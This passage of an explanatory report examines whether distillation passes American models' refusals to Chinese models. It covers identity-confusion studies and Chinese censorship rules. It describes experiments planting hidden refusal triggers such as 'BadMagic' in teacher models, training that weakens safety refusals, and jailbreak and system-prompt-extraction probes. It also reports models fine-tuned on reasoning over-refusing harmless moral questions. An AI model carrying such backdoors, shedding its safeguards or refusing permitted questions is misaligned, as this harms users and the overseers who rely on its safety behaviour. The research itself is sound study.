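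About 2 percent of the tokens in the answers accounted for much of this influence. At those points, the cautious and reckless teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words. When the researchers left those tokens out of training, the difference between Granite students was 64 percent smaller than when they left out the same number of random tokens. For Qwen students, it was 28 percent smaller. A developer reading the answers would have had little chance of spotting the pattern.

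However, the students showed no consistent difference on two standard tests of refusal. The cautious and reckless teachers themselves refused harmful requests at about the same rates, so the students had no difference in refusals to inherit. The experiment supports the transfer of a general attitude to harm between unrelated models, but it doesn't show whether refusals can transfer too.

In October 2026, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues in Abu Dhabi and Indonesia published an experiment on refusals, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained teacher models to refuse any request that contained a hidden trigger, such as the word "BadMagic", and to answer other requests normally. The teachers refused almost every request that contained a trigger. The researchers then trained student models on the teachers' answers to 3,000 ordinary questions, or on sequences of numbers,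 and tested whether the students had learned the trigger.

Students that trained on the teachers' text did not. They refused 1.72 percent of the requests that contained a trigger, compared with 2.19 percent before training. Other students learned from the teacher's full output probabilities, which means reducing this quantity at each position:

Σ p(v) ln [p(v) / q(v)]

The sum covers the possible next tokens v, where p is the teacher's probability for each token and q is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "The" a 95 percent chance of starting an answer and "I'm" a 4 percent chance. The text will nearly always start with "The", so a student trained only on text learns almost nothing about "I'm", while one trained on the probabilities learns about its 4 percent chance from every example.

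The table gives the results for the most successful trigger, a combination of common words, after training on the ordinary questions.

| Student | Refused before training | Refused after training on text | Refused after training on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 3% | 69% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0% | 56.5% |

Like these triggers, a refusal norm leaves little sign in answers to unrelated questions. A model that refuses to give bomb recipes still answers cooking questions normally. If a developer removes the refusals from its collection, a student trained on the remaining text may learn as little about the norm as these students learned about "BadMagic". But a trigger is arbitrary, while most models can already recognise a bomb recipe as dangerous, so the experiment could understate how easily an ordinary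 refusal would transfer. Most of its results also come from a single training run, and every student came from the same model family as its teacher.

Covert querying mostly yields text, so it mostly allows the weaker form of transfer. Full probabilities are available to anyone who downloads an open American model, and to developers who distil their own large models into smaller ones, as Alibaba did for Qwen3. If American refusals entered a large Chinese model through its training text, they could spread quite efficiently to the smaller models distilled from it.

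Mansurov and colleagues also noticed that students rarely repeated the teacher's refusal word for word. The teachers always used the same sentence, but a search for it found no inherited refusals, even in the student that a judge model scored at 85.5 percent. Searching only for identical sentences will therefore miss some refusals that came from a teacher.

### DeepSeek's censorship and an American student

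Political censorship differs so much between countries that it is useful for tracing what a student model inherits. *R1dacted* (2025) uses the term "local censorship" for behaviour specific to one developer's model that reflects that developer's policies or culture, and gives DeepSeek's refusals on sensitive political topics as its example. If an American model started avoiding the subject of Tiananmen Square after training on DeepSeek's answers, the avoidance would almost certainly have come from those answers.

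In July 2026, CTGT, a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of AI models, tested whether distillation transfers censorship. Its founder described the test on Hacker News, under the name cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. The company trained OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models on DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers to financial problems, then compared the models' answers to 152 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair concerned China and the other a similar subject elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. The pairs let the company distinguish censorship about China from a general reluctance to discuss atrocities.

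Four models from American companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with 96 human ratings. On the main political pairs, the scores for DeepSeek's answers about Chinese subjects and about their counterparts differed by 45 points. Every student stayed within one point of the model it had started from. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, DeepSeek claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while its student said evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in internment-type facilities.

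The training data contained nothing politically sensitive about China, so several readers called the result obvious. One compared it to training a model on forestry and finding no censorship in it. cgorlla replied that the company had expected the result but wanted data to support it. That is a fair defence, since subliminal learning had given people a reason to worry. A student trained on DeepSeek's answers about Tiananmen Square might well behave differently, but the test didn't cover that case.

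The training also used very few examples. A passage that one critic quoted from CTGT's write-up mentions 176 examples for one kind of training and 181 for another. Subliminal transfer between different models was weak even with a million examples, so a couple of hundred would be unlikely to reveal it.

Semafor points out that CTGT tested only one pair of models, didn't include prompts that might trigger ordinary safety refusals, and didn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. CTGT also has a commercial interest. It builds customised models for financial firms, some of which hesitate to use anything derived from Chinese models. The models it sells don't use Chinese ones, but reassuring results could expand its market. It has also discussed the findings with US officials. CTGT published its prompts, scoring rules and code, so other researchers can repeat the test.

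Despite these limits, the test resembles what Chinese developers allegedly did with Claude, except that the countries are reversed. If a few hundred financial answers don't make an American model avoid Chinese politics, clean answers to programming problems probably don't make a Chinese model adopt American refusals. But the alleged collections were much larger and may have accidentally included some refusals.

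### Training that weakens refusals

Distillation can make a student refuse less than it did before, even when the teacher refuses well. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (September 2026), Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues trained small chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on harmless instructions. Each student learned partly from reference answers supplied with the instructions and partly from the probabilities of a larger model in its own family. All the teachers and students had already had safety training.

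The researchers also trained students on the reference answers alone, so the teacher's effect can be separated from the effect of further training. The table shows how often each student complied with harmful requests on the test where distillation changed that rate most.

| Student | Original model | After reference answers only | After reference answers and teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
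| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Refusals in Gemma and Qwen weakened about as much without the teacher as with it. Most of this weakening seems to have come from further training on harmless material, whoever wrote the answers. Only Llama's refusals weakened much more with a teacher.

The layout of the training examples also had a large effect. The figures above come from examples in the usual chat layout, with markers separating the user's turn from the assistant's. When the researchers removed the markers during training, the distilled Gemma student complied with 19.2 percent of the harmful requests and the Qwen student with 17.8 percent, close to their original rates. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that a model's learned habit of refusing is closely tied to the markers, so training on many harmless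 examples in that layout may weaken that tie. Chat developers normally train with the markers, so the larger losses of refusal are probably more typical.

Reasoning data poses a similar problem. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with matched ordinary chat models. On one set of harmful requests, the distilled reasoning models scored 20 percent for safety, compared with 80 percent for the ordinary models. Models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning also began refusing harmless questions about whether an action was wrong. Their refusal rate on those questions rose from less than 1 percent to 83 percent, and their accuracy fell from 59 to 26 percent.

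Those figures come from different groups of models, so there may be no single model that had both problems. They still make inherited over-refusals harder to identify. If a Chinese reasoning model declines a harmless moral question, it may have copied an American teacher, or the refusal may be a side effect of training on reasoning.

### Can refusals survive if safeguards don't?

Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that American companies use against bioweapons and cyberattacks. This seems to contradict the idea that Chinese models inherit American refusals. If distillation removes Claude's protections, it is not obvious how it could also make Kimi or Qwen sound like Claude when they refuse.

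A student model can't learn all of another model's safeguards from its text, because they also include customer checks, monitoring and filters. Anthropic's argument on this point is well founded, even though its post reports no tests of distilled models.

It is also probably right about the kind of distillation it describes. The February campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use, where good answers rarely contain refusals. Experiments by Mansurov and CTGT suggest that such data would pass few refusals to the student, and those by Budathoki and Kini suggest that it could weaken the student's existing refusals.

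The claim that models inherit refusals from another model's answers has better support when a developer trains on broad conversations, such as those from ShareGPT, and leaves the refusals in. The student model can then imitate the refusals directly, without a hidden signal or a shared starting model. The models Hartford complained about learned to refuse this way.

A single developer could train on both kinds of answers, with and without refusals. Suppose a company in Beijing trains a chatbot in 2024 on 50,000 ordinary conversations with an American model, including 500 refusals. In 2026 it adds five million coding answers from the same American developer, with the refusals filtered out. The first collection could teach the chatbot to decline to tell a racist joke in American phrases, but might contain nothing about writing malware. The second could make the chatbot much better at programming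 and weaken its refusals in general. The finished model could still decline the joke in an American way, yet help a hacker whom the American model would have refused.

A chatbot may also refuse a plain request for malware in wording close to Claude's, then comply when the user presents the same request as homework. Compliance tests would show that it had lost a safeguard, even though a comparison of refusals would still show a resemblance to Claude.

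Most companies do some of their own safety training after distillation, which could replace the teacher's influence. Tang and Yen tested this on students of their cautious, reckless and unmodified teachers. Preference training made the students more careful, but students of the reckless teacher were still less careful than students of the unmodified one. Supervised training on safety examples made students less inclined to avoid harm. So a developer that chooses its own refusal policy may still release a model with some of its teacher's leanings.

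## Why do some models say they are ChatGPT or Claude, and what does it prove?

Soon after DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users noticed that it called itself ChatGPT. TechCrunch got the same answer in its own tests, which it described in a report also published by EMEA Tribune as *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT*. The model identified itself as a version of GPT-4 from 2023, and when asked about DeepSeek's programming interface, it gave instructions for OpenAI's. The programmer Simon Willison got a reply saying it was "based on OpenAI's GPT-4 architecture". Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT* quotes the AI researcher Lucas Beyer, who asked eight times and got ChatGPT five times and DeepSeek three times. With only eight answers, the true rate of ChatGPT answers could be anywhere from about 25 to 90 percent.

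Identity confusion is when a model falsely says it is another developer's model. Some people treated DeepSeek's case as settled, as in the TechRadar headline "DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT, and I think that's all the proof I need". Experts disagreed about the cause. According to unwire.pro, a Hong Kong technology site, Mike Cook of King's College London thought that the training data for DeepSeek's V3 model probably contained a lot of ChatGPT's output. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute doubted that accidental exposure to such text would make a model's answers so similar to GPT-4's, down to the punchlines of its jokes. DeepSeek denies deliberately training V3's base model on OpenAI's answers.

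Other cases are less clearly the result of copying. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes several. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to acknowledge that OpenAI had built it and sent a user to an OpenAI page for developers. iFlytek denied that Spark was ChatGPT under another name and blamed widely used training data that contained OpenAI links. Krutrim, an Indian model, has also claimed to come from OpenAI.

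Google's Gemini-Pro said in Chinese that it was Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. When a user asked Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, in Chinese whether Baidu had developed it, Bard said yes and denied that Google had. It gave the same answer after the user switched to English. Google's Chinese training text probably contained many answers in which a chatbot introduced itself as Wenxin. That is a more likely explanation than Google distilling Baidu's model, so a false name does not prove distillation.

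### How a model gets its name

A model answers "Who are you?" the way it answers anything else, by producing text that its training has made probable. Suppose its training data contain 900 answers that begin "I am ChatGPT" and 100 that begin "I am DeepSeek". If nothing else affected its answer, it would call itself ChatGPT about nine times in ten. The developer can correct this by fine-tuning the model on a few thousand examples with the right name. By the time Li and colleagues tested Spark, it answered every question about its identity with the same scripted introduction.

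A developer can also supply the name in a system prompt, an instruction the model receives before the user's message, such as "The assistant is Claude, created by Anthropic." People who use a model through its programming interface often don't get the developer's system prompt, so the model may identify itself less reliably. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-4o, accessed this way, gave confused answers about its identity, particularly when researchers asked which version of Claude it was. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave similarly confused answers. A question that contains a name can therefore prompt a leading American developer's model to make a false claim about its identity.

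### Two measures of resemblance

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried to turn such anecdotes into measurements. Their first measure is how often a model contradicts the facts about itself under pressure. They started with 25 questions, such as "Which team or company developed you?", and added versions in other languages to make 50 prompts. They embedded these in jailbreaks, prompts designed to push a model out of its usual behaviour, often by having it play a role. A program called GPTFuzz kept the prompts that worked, altered them and tried again, while GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against the facts.

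The strict score is the share of attempts in which the model claimed to be another known model or to come from another known company. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.25, but only 0.07 on a harder version that excludes prompts containing identity-related words. Qwen-Max and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus also had high scores, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost no suspicious answers. Because GPTFuzz concentrates on prompts that succeed, a score of 0.25 doesn't mean an ordinary user would get a false name a quarter of the time.

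The second measure is similarity to GPT-4o. The researchers gave the models general questions, maths problems and prompts from ShareGPT. A judge model then rated how closely each answer matched GPT-4o's in style, logic and content, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (very similar).

| Model | Developer | Similarity to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, earlier version | OpenAI (US) | 4.240 |
| Qwen-Max | Alibaba (China) | 4.174 |
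| Qwen 2.5 72B | Alibaba (China) | 4.141 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (China) | 4.102 |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu (China) | 4.045 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft (US) | 4.045 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral (France) | 3.898 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google (US) | 3.880 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic (US) | 3.740 |
| Doubao-Pro | ByteDance (China) | 3.720 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta (US) | 3.628 |

Qwen-Max is almost as similar to GPT-4o as OpenAI's earlier version is. But ByteDance's Doubao, also a Chinese model, is among the least similar, slightly below Claude. That fits the report that ByteDance's founder had barred researchers from distilling rivals' models, and it counts against the general claim that Chinese models are copies of American ones.

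The scores don't show how much distillation took place. Lee and colleagues describe Phi-4 as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, yet it scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models. A model's ability also affects its score. On the maths problems alone, Claude scored 4.11 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.13, probably because two models that solve an equation correctly will write similar working even if neither was trained on the other's output.

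To check that the measure responds to distillation, the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on their evaluation data. Its similarity score on the general questions rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three. Some of that rise could be memorisation, because the model was tested on its training data, so the check is weak evidence of how the measure would respond to distillation on other questions. None of the three question sets was chosen to provoke refusals, so a high score is not evidence that a model declines the same requests as GPT-4o.

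### Base models give more false names

Lee and colleagues also compared base models with their instruct versions, which were trained further as assistants. The table gives their strict identity scores.

| Model | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.208 | 0.001 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.211 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.082 |

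Lee and colleagues conclude that base models show "higher distillation degrees". A simpler explanation is that nobody had yet taught the base models a name. The larger Llama model, which Meta developed in the United States, scored highest but was the least similar to GPT-4o in the other test. Its base version probably learned the names of chatbots from web pages. Lee and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the smallest Qwen model, which often called itself GPT.

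A correct name proves little about how a model was trained. Alibaba's fine-tuning cut the Qwen models' false claims to almost zero, but the 72B instruct model's answers are still among the closest to GPT-4o's. Phi-4 is similar. It mostly said that Microsoft had developed it, sometimes together with OpenAI, and Lee and colleagues infer that Microsoft deliberately curated the data about its identity. A developer can therefore train a model on another model's answers and correct the name it gives without removing anything else it learned, including any refusals.

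### Did Qwen-Max learn Claude's refusals?

In the same study, the open Qwen 2.5 models mostly referred to GPT when they gave a false identity, but the closed Qwen-Max often referred to Claude. Claude-related answers made up 32 percent of Qwen-Max's strict-score samples, or about 8 percent of all attempts, given its strict score of 0.25.

In these answers, Qwen-Max typically refused to play a role, then said it was Claude. Lee and colleagues print one such answer next to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reply to the same kind of attack, and the key passage is the same in both. They conclude that Qwen-Max has "significantly absorbed Claude's safety alignment mechanisms".

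The matching passage is good evidence that Qwen-Max trained on some of Claude's refusals. A model could pick up Claude's name from a news article, but it is unlikely to learn from one to refuse role-play in Claude's words and then introduce itself as Claude. It is unknown how the refusals reached Qwen-Max's training data. The version tested dates from September 2024, long before the 2026 campaigns that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, and people also post Claude's refusals online.

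The conclusion about safety mechanisms goes too far, because the researchers didn't test what Qwen-Max refuses. These conversations involved harmless questions about who had made the model, and it declined a role. It could have learned Claude's way of declining a role while keeping Alibaba's threshold for refusing questions about weapons or sex. A direct test would give the same borderline requests to Qwen-Max, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 72B. If Qwen-Max had learned Claude's threshold, its decisions should be closer to Claude's than to Qwen 2.5 72B's.

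### Can hallucination explain it?

Li and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in the Spartacus study. They asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions about identity, stopping as soon as a model gave a confused answer. Seven models (25.93 percent) did so. Confused answers included false claims about a model's abilities as well as its maker, but 63 percent of the cases were mistakes about who created the model.

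The researchers then tested whether the confused models were actually other models under different names. They gave models questions from a public dataset, counted how often the answers used each part of speech, such as nouns and verbs, and compared the totals. Two versions of GPT-2 had very similar totals, but confused models generally differed from the models they claimed to be. Li and colleagues therefore ruled out reuse or replication and attributed the confusion to hallucination, a model's tendency to make up false statements.

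Their test can detect a company that is reselling ChatGPT under its own name, but it can't rule out training on ChatGPT's answers. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 100,000 answers, including 500 from ChatGPT, 50 of which contain the name "ChatGPT". The other 99,500 answers will largely determine how many nouns the model uses, so its noun count could be very different from ChatGPT's. The model could still have learned from those 50 answers to call itself ChatGPT.

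The measure was also unstable. Some pairs of models from different companies, such as DeepSeek and Yi-34B, looked alike on one set of questions and different on another. And the study assumed that developers were acting in good faith. Its definition of good faith excluded developers who use another company's interface and falsely claim the result as their own, so it did not cover covert distillation.

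Calling the answer a hallucination doesn't explain where the name came from. A made-up answer could name any company, so if a model keeps naming OpenAI, its training text must have made that answer likely. That text could have come from web pages, public datasets or direct querying of OpenAI's models.

### The 2026 results

Identity confusion was still common in January 2026. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) mainly tried to extract the hidden system prompts of 41 commercial models, but they also recorded which developer each model named. Eleven models (26.8 percent) named the wrong one. Six never gave the right answer in repeated attempts, and three corrected themselves when challenged. The exact rate is a little uncertain because the paper's breakdown lists only ten confused models, including one from a company with no models on the paper's list of those tested.

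Models from many countries made false claims about who developed them. Models from the American developers Arcee and the Allen Institute for AI claimed to come from OpenAI, and one from France's Mistral claimed to come from Anthropic. Four models claimed to come from DeepSeek, including one from the American company Prime Intellect. By then, other developers' models were picking up DeepSeek's name, as DeepSeek's models had earlier picked up OpenAI's.

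Some of the wrong answers correctly pointed to the model's ancestry. TNG, a German company, assembled its R1T Chimera from DeepSeek's open models, and the result identified itself as DeepSeek's. ByteDance built UI-TARS on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and it named Alibaba Cloud. But ByteDance's Seed 1.6 named both OpenAI and Anthropic, despite the founder's ban on distillation. Either the ban wasn't followed or the names came from another source, such as web pages.

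The models' answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. StepFun's Step3 said it was DeepSeek-R1 when Zheng and colleagues asked it to reflect on itself, and GPT-4 when they used role-play. It identified itself as StepFun's model only when they appealed to authority. Microsoft's Phi-4 claimed to be OpenAI's when they appealed to authority, but named Microsoft under the other approaches.

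*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) used more elaborate questions. One asked the model to imagine a museum exhibit about itself and complete the sentence "This creation was developed by". In another, the user was a film detective looking for the organisation behind the model. If the model was evasive, an AI interviewer followed up to three times, and another AI judged the conversation. Each of the 16 models had 90 or 120 conversations.

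MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82 percent of its conversations, Qwen3.5-Plus in 74 percent, Step-3.5-Flash in 66 percent and Kimi K2.5 in 61 percent. The rates for GPT-5.4-Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 were close to zero. Including hedged and fictional answers raised MiniMax's rate to 96 percent. The false names were mostly those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Krishna and Jain describe their evidence as correlational, and no person checked all of the AI judge's verdicts.

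These rates can fall quickly. Kimi's dropped from 61 percent in version K2.5 to 11 percent in K2.6, and Qwen's from 74 percent in 3.5-Plus to 14 percent in 3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspect that the developers trained the newer models more thoroughly on their own identity.

Kimi's writing style changed in the opposite direction. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) asked leading models to name the company behind stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot for 93 percent of Kimi K2.5's texts and 77 percent of K2.6's. It and two other models attributed at least 89 percent of the texts by the next release, K3, to Claude. A model that doesn't recognise a new writer may fall back on a familiar name. But the researchers also found specific habits of Claude's in K3's texts, such as dry wit,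 and a separate statistical analysis of style showed the same shift.

In these studies, Kimi made fewer false claims about its identity just before its prose became more like Claude's. Grok also shows a poor match between the name a model gives and the models it was distilled from. Desai and colleagues note Elon Musk's testimony that his company xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and the detectors attributed most of Grok 4.7's texts to GPT. Yet Grok 4.1 Fast almost never gave a false identity in Krishna and Jain's tests.

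Both identity studies reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, so a model that gives an unexpected name may not be the one advertised. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identified models from their one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a sound". Of 96 OpenRouter connections to open models, 92 matched the advertised model. One sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was Google's Gemma 4, and it identified itself as Gemma. An identity study would have counted that correct answer as confusion. Likewise, if Moonshot was secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, replies to those requests that named Claude would have been correct.

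Parikh also found signs of hidden text in front of the user's message. A one-line question used 12 tokens with GPT-4o, but at least 90 with Kimi K3 and 181 with MiniMax M3. Such text might tell a model its name, which would hide any confusion it would otherwise show about its identity. Four mismatches out of 96, only one of them a confirmed substitution, are too few to explain the rates in either study.

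### How much should a claim change one's mind?

Suppose a newly released foreign model repeatedly says it is ChatGPT, in answer to a neutral question. How much this supports an explanation depends on how much more often models make the claim when the explanation is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule puts this as a formula:

odds after the claim = odds before × P(claim if true) / P(claim if false)

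If claims to be ChatGPT are twice as common among models distilled from it as among other models, such a claim doubles the odds that the model's developer distilled ChatGPT. Odds of 1:1 would become 2:1, raising the probability from 50 to 67 percent.

Deliberate distillation and web contamination can both affect the same model, so it is best to consider the combinations. The numbers below are illustrative assumptions.

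| What the training data contained | Probability before the claim | Chance that the model makes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT answers collected deliberately, and others from the web | 36% | 50% |
| Only answers collected deliberately | 4% | 40% |
| Only answers from the web | 54% | 25% |
| Neither | 6% | 1% |

Before the model says it is ChatGPT, these numbers give a 40 percent chance of deliberate distillation and a 90 percent chance of web contamination. The second is high because contamination is hard to avoid in web text collected since 2022. Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a 33.2 percent chance that the model calls itself ChatGPT. The two rows with deliberate distillation account for 19.6 of those points, so the claim raises the probability of deliberate distillation from 40 percent to 19.6 / 33.2, or 59 percent.

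We also assume that the chance a model has picked up some of its refusals from American models' answers is 40 percent if its developer distilled deliberately, 20 percent if the web was the only source, and 5 percent if there was neither. The first figure is only 40 percent because many developers want reasoning and code and may filter refusals out. The last is above zero because public datasets could still pass some refusals on.

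| Explanation | Before | After the claim | If the model never makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate distillation | 40% | 59% | 31% |
| Web contamination | 90% | 95% | 88% |
| Inherited refusals | 27% | 32% | 25% |

A model's claim to be ChatGPT or Claude makes deliberate distillation noticeably more likely but is far from proving it. Web contamination was already very likely, so the claim barely changes its probability. Inherited refusals become only slightly more likely, since a model can learn a name from text that contains no refusals.

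The least certain of these numbers is how much more common the claim is among deliberately distilled models. One rough check is to compare the identity studies with the accusations that the NSA, CISA and FBI made against six Chinese developers. In Krishna and Jain's tests, the five models most prone to false claims all came from accused developers. But in Zheng and colleagues' tests, only one of the seven models from accused developers was confused about its identity, compared with about three in ten of the others. The accusations are an unreliable guide to which developers distilled American models, because China disputes them and developers the agencies didn't accuse may also have trained on American models' answers.

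If distilled models claimed to be ChatGPT or Claude five times as often as other models, such a claim would raise the probability of deliberate distillation from 40 to 77 percent. If they did so half as often, as a literal reading of the results from Zheng and colleagues would suggest, the probability would fall to 25 percent. The evidence doesn't show which ratio is closer to the truth, so the claim isn't proof of distillation.

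If a model calls itself ChatGPT only after the user has mentioned ChatGPT, the claim is almost worthless as evidence. It is much more informative when a model names Claude unprompted in the middle of a refusal, as Qwen-Max did, because the name and the refusal probably came from the same text. If such a response were ten times as likely from a model with inherited refusals as from one without, it would raise the probability of inheritance from 27 to 79 percent. Researchers would still need to test the model on borderline requests to find out whether it had learned when to refuse from Claude, or only how to phrase a refusal.

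## Where do Chinese models' refusals differ from American ones?

Chinese and American models differ most over Chinese politics. Chinese models often refuse or dodge questions about Taiwan, Xinjiang or the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown that American models answer, and American influence can't explain much of that difference. The two groups agree more on refusing requests involving ordinary harms such as weapons and fraud. American data could have had more influence there, though Chinese law also requires many of those refusals.

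### What Chinese law requires

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in China. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the main duties. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Article 17 requires a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which enforces the rules, counted 238 services that did so in 2024.

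Article 4 also bans content that promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. American companies restrict much of the same material.

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document that turned these duties into tests. It lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and failures in specialised services such as medical advice. A developer needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, covering the first two groups, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that builds on this document, took effect in November 2025.

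The test questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects, so developers can't pass by training their models to refuse everything about Chinese politics. This gives developers a reason to train models to give approved answers instead, which counting refusals wouldn't detect.

The CAC also checks services after launch. Pan and Xu quote its report on a campaign from April to July 2025, during which the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their blocking of political and pornographic content. Regulation can therefore affect a model's training data as well as its filters.

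### What developers do about it

To train its R1 model for safety, according to its 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers written by models, labelled each answer safe or unsafe under its own guidelines, and trained a scoring model on the labels. Even if another company's model wrote some of those answers, DeepSeek's labels determined which ones R1 was trained to favour. DeepSeek's in-house safety test has 28 categories in four groups: discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour and ethical problems. No group is named for politics, although the Chinese rules list political content first.

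DeepSeek also evaluated R1 on public English safety tests, including XSTest and Do-Not-Answer. Chinese developers who adjust their models until they score well on such tests could come to share Western refusal thresholds without training on any American refusals.

Alibaba has been more explicit about politics. Its Qwen3Guard models, released in 2025 to check requests and answers, have a category for politically sensitive topics alongside violence, sexual content and self-harm. They also label content as safe, unsafe or "controversial", which covers cases where people disagree or the context matters. Businesses that use Qwen3Guard can choose whether to block controversial material, so Alibaba evidently expects some customers to want different thresholds.

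For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. One had written prompts to test whether a government chatbot would produce any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on a list compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. Another, at a large social media company, worked in a team of four who each monitored a different set of keywords.

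Some companies did as little as they could. An engineer at an e-commerce company told interviewers that it would aim to be the second least compliant company on AI safety, since the safest product would give customers a worse experience. An outside tester said his boss had hinted that testers should let the defending team win. Most testing happened after the product had been built, when a serious finding could delay its release.

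These accounts suggest why Chinese models might be strict about listed political terms and less careful elsewhere. However, more than half of the interviewees had less than a year of experience, and the products they worked on included fashion apps and school tutoring. Their employers may not resemble DeepSeek or Alibaba.

The interviews also show American tools being used for local purposes. One academic researcher praised constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles, because he could quickly rewrite the principles when laws changed. Another tester had ChatGPT rewrite false stories in many versions, which his team used to attack the model it was testing. Chinese researchers and testers can therefore use American methods and text in safety work without adopting American refusal norms.

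### Filters outside the model

Chinese services also block content with filters separate from the model. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) studied five services in March 2025. The researchers put 80 sensitive questions to each service in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each, and inspected the data passing between the service and the browser. The table shows how many of the 80 questions each service blocked at least once.

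| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The filters sometimes blocked answers the model had already written. When asked who leads China, Qwen wrote that it was Xi Jinping, and the service then replaced the answer with a content warning. Filters that checked the user's question were very consistent, but those that checked the answer were not. Of 349 questions whose answers a service blocked at least once, only 29 had their answers blocked in all five attempts. This makes sense because a model words its answer differently each time and may not always use a forbidden term.

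These blocks can easily distort a comparison, though they aren't evidence for or against inheritance. Doubao's filter returned "Sorry, I can't answer your question" as if it were an ordinary reply, so a researcher who saw only the chat window would have recorded a refusal by the model.

### Questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. They took the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Most of the models dated from 2023, but DeepSeek's model and GPT-4o were from 2025.

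When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time, and GPT-4o never refused. All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but the language mattered much less than the model's country of origin. This counts against the idea that Chinese models refuse only because Chinese-language text has already been censored.

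Pan and Xu also picked 30 questions on less sensitive subjects, which people in China can look up on Baidu's search engine. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these. If Chinese models were simply less capable, or if Chinese customers preferred cautious chatbots, a similar gap should have appeared on both sets.

ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models and was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. That is what one would expect if the rules made later models stricter, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its developer may have differed from the others in other ways. Pan and Xu say their study can't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

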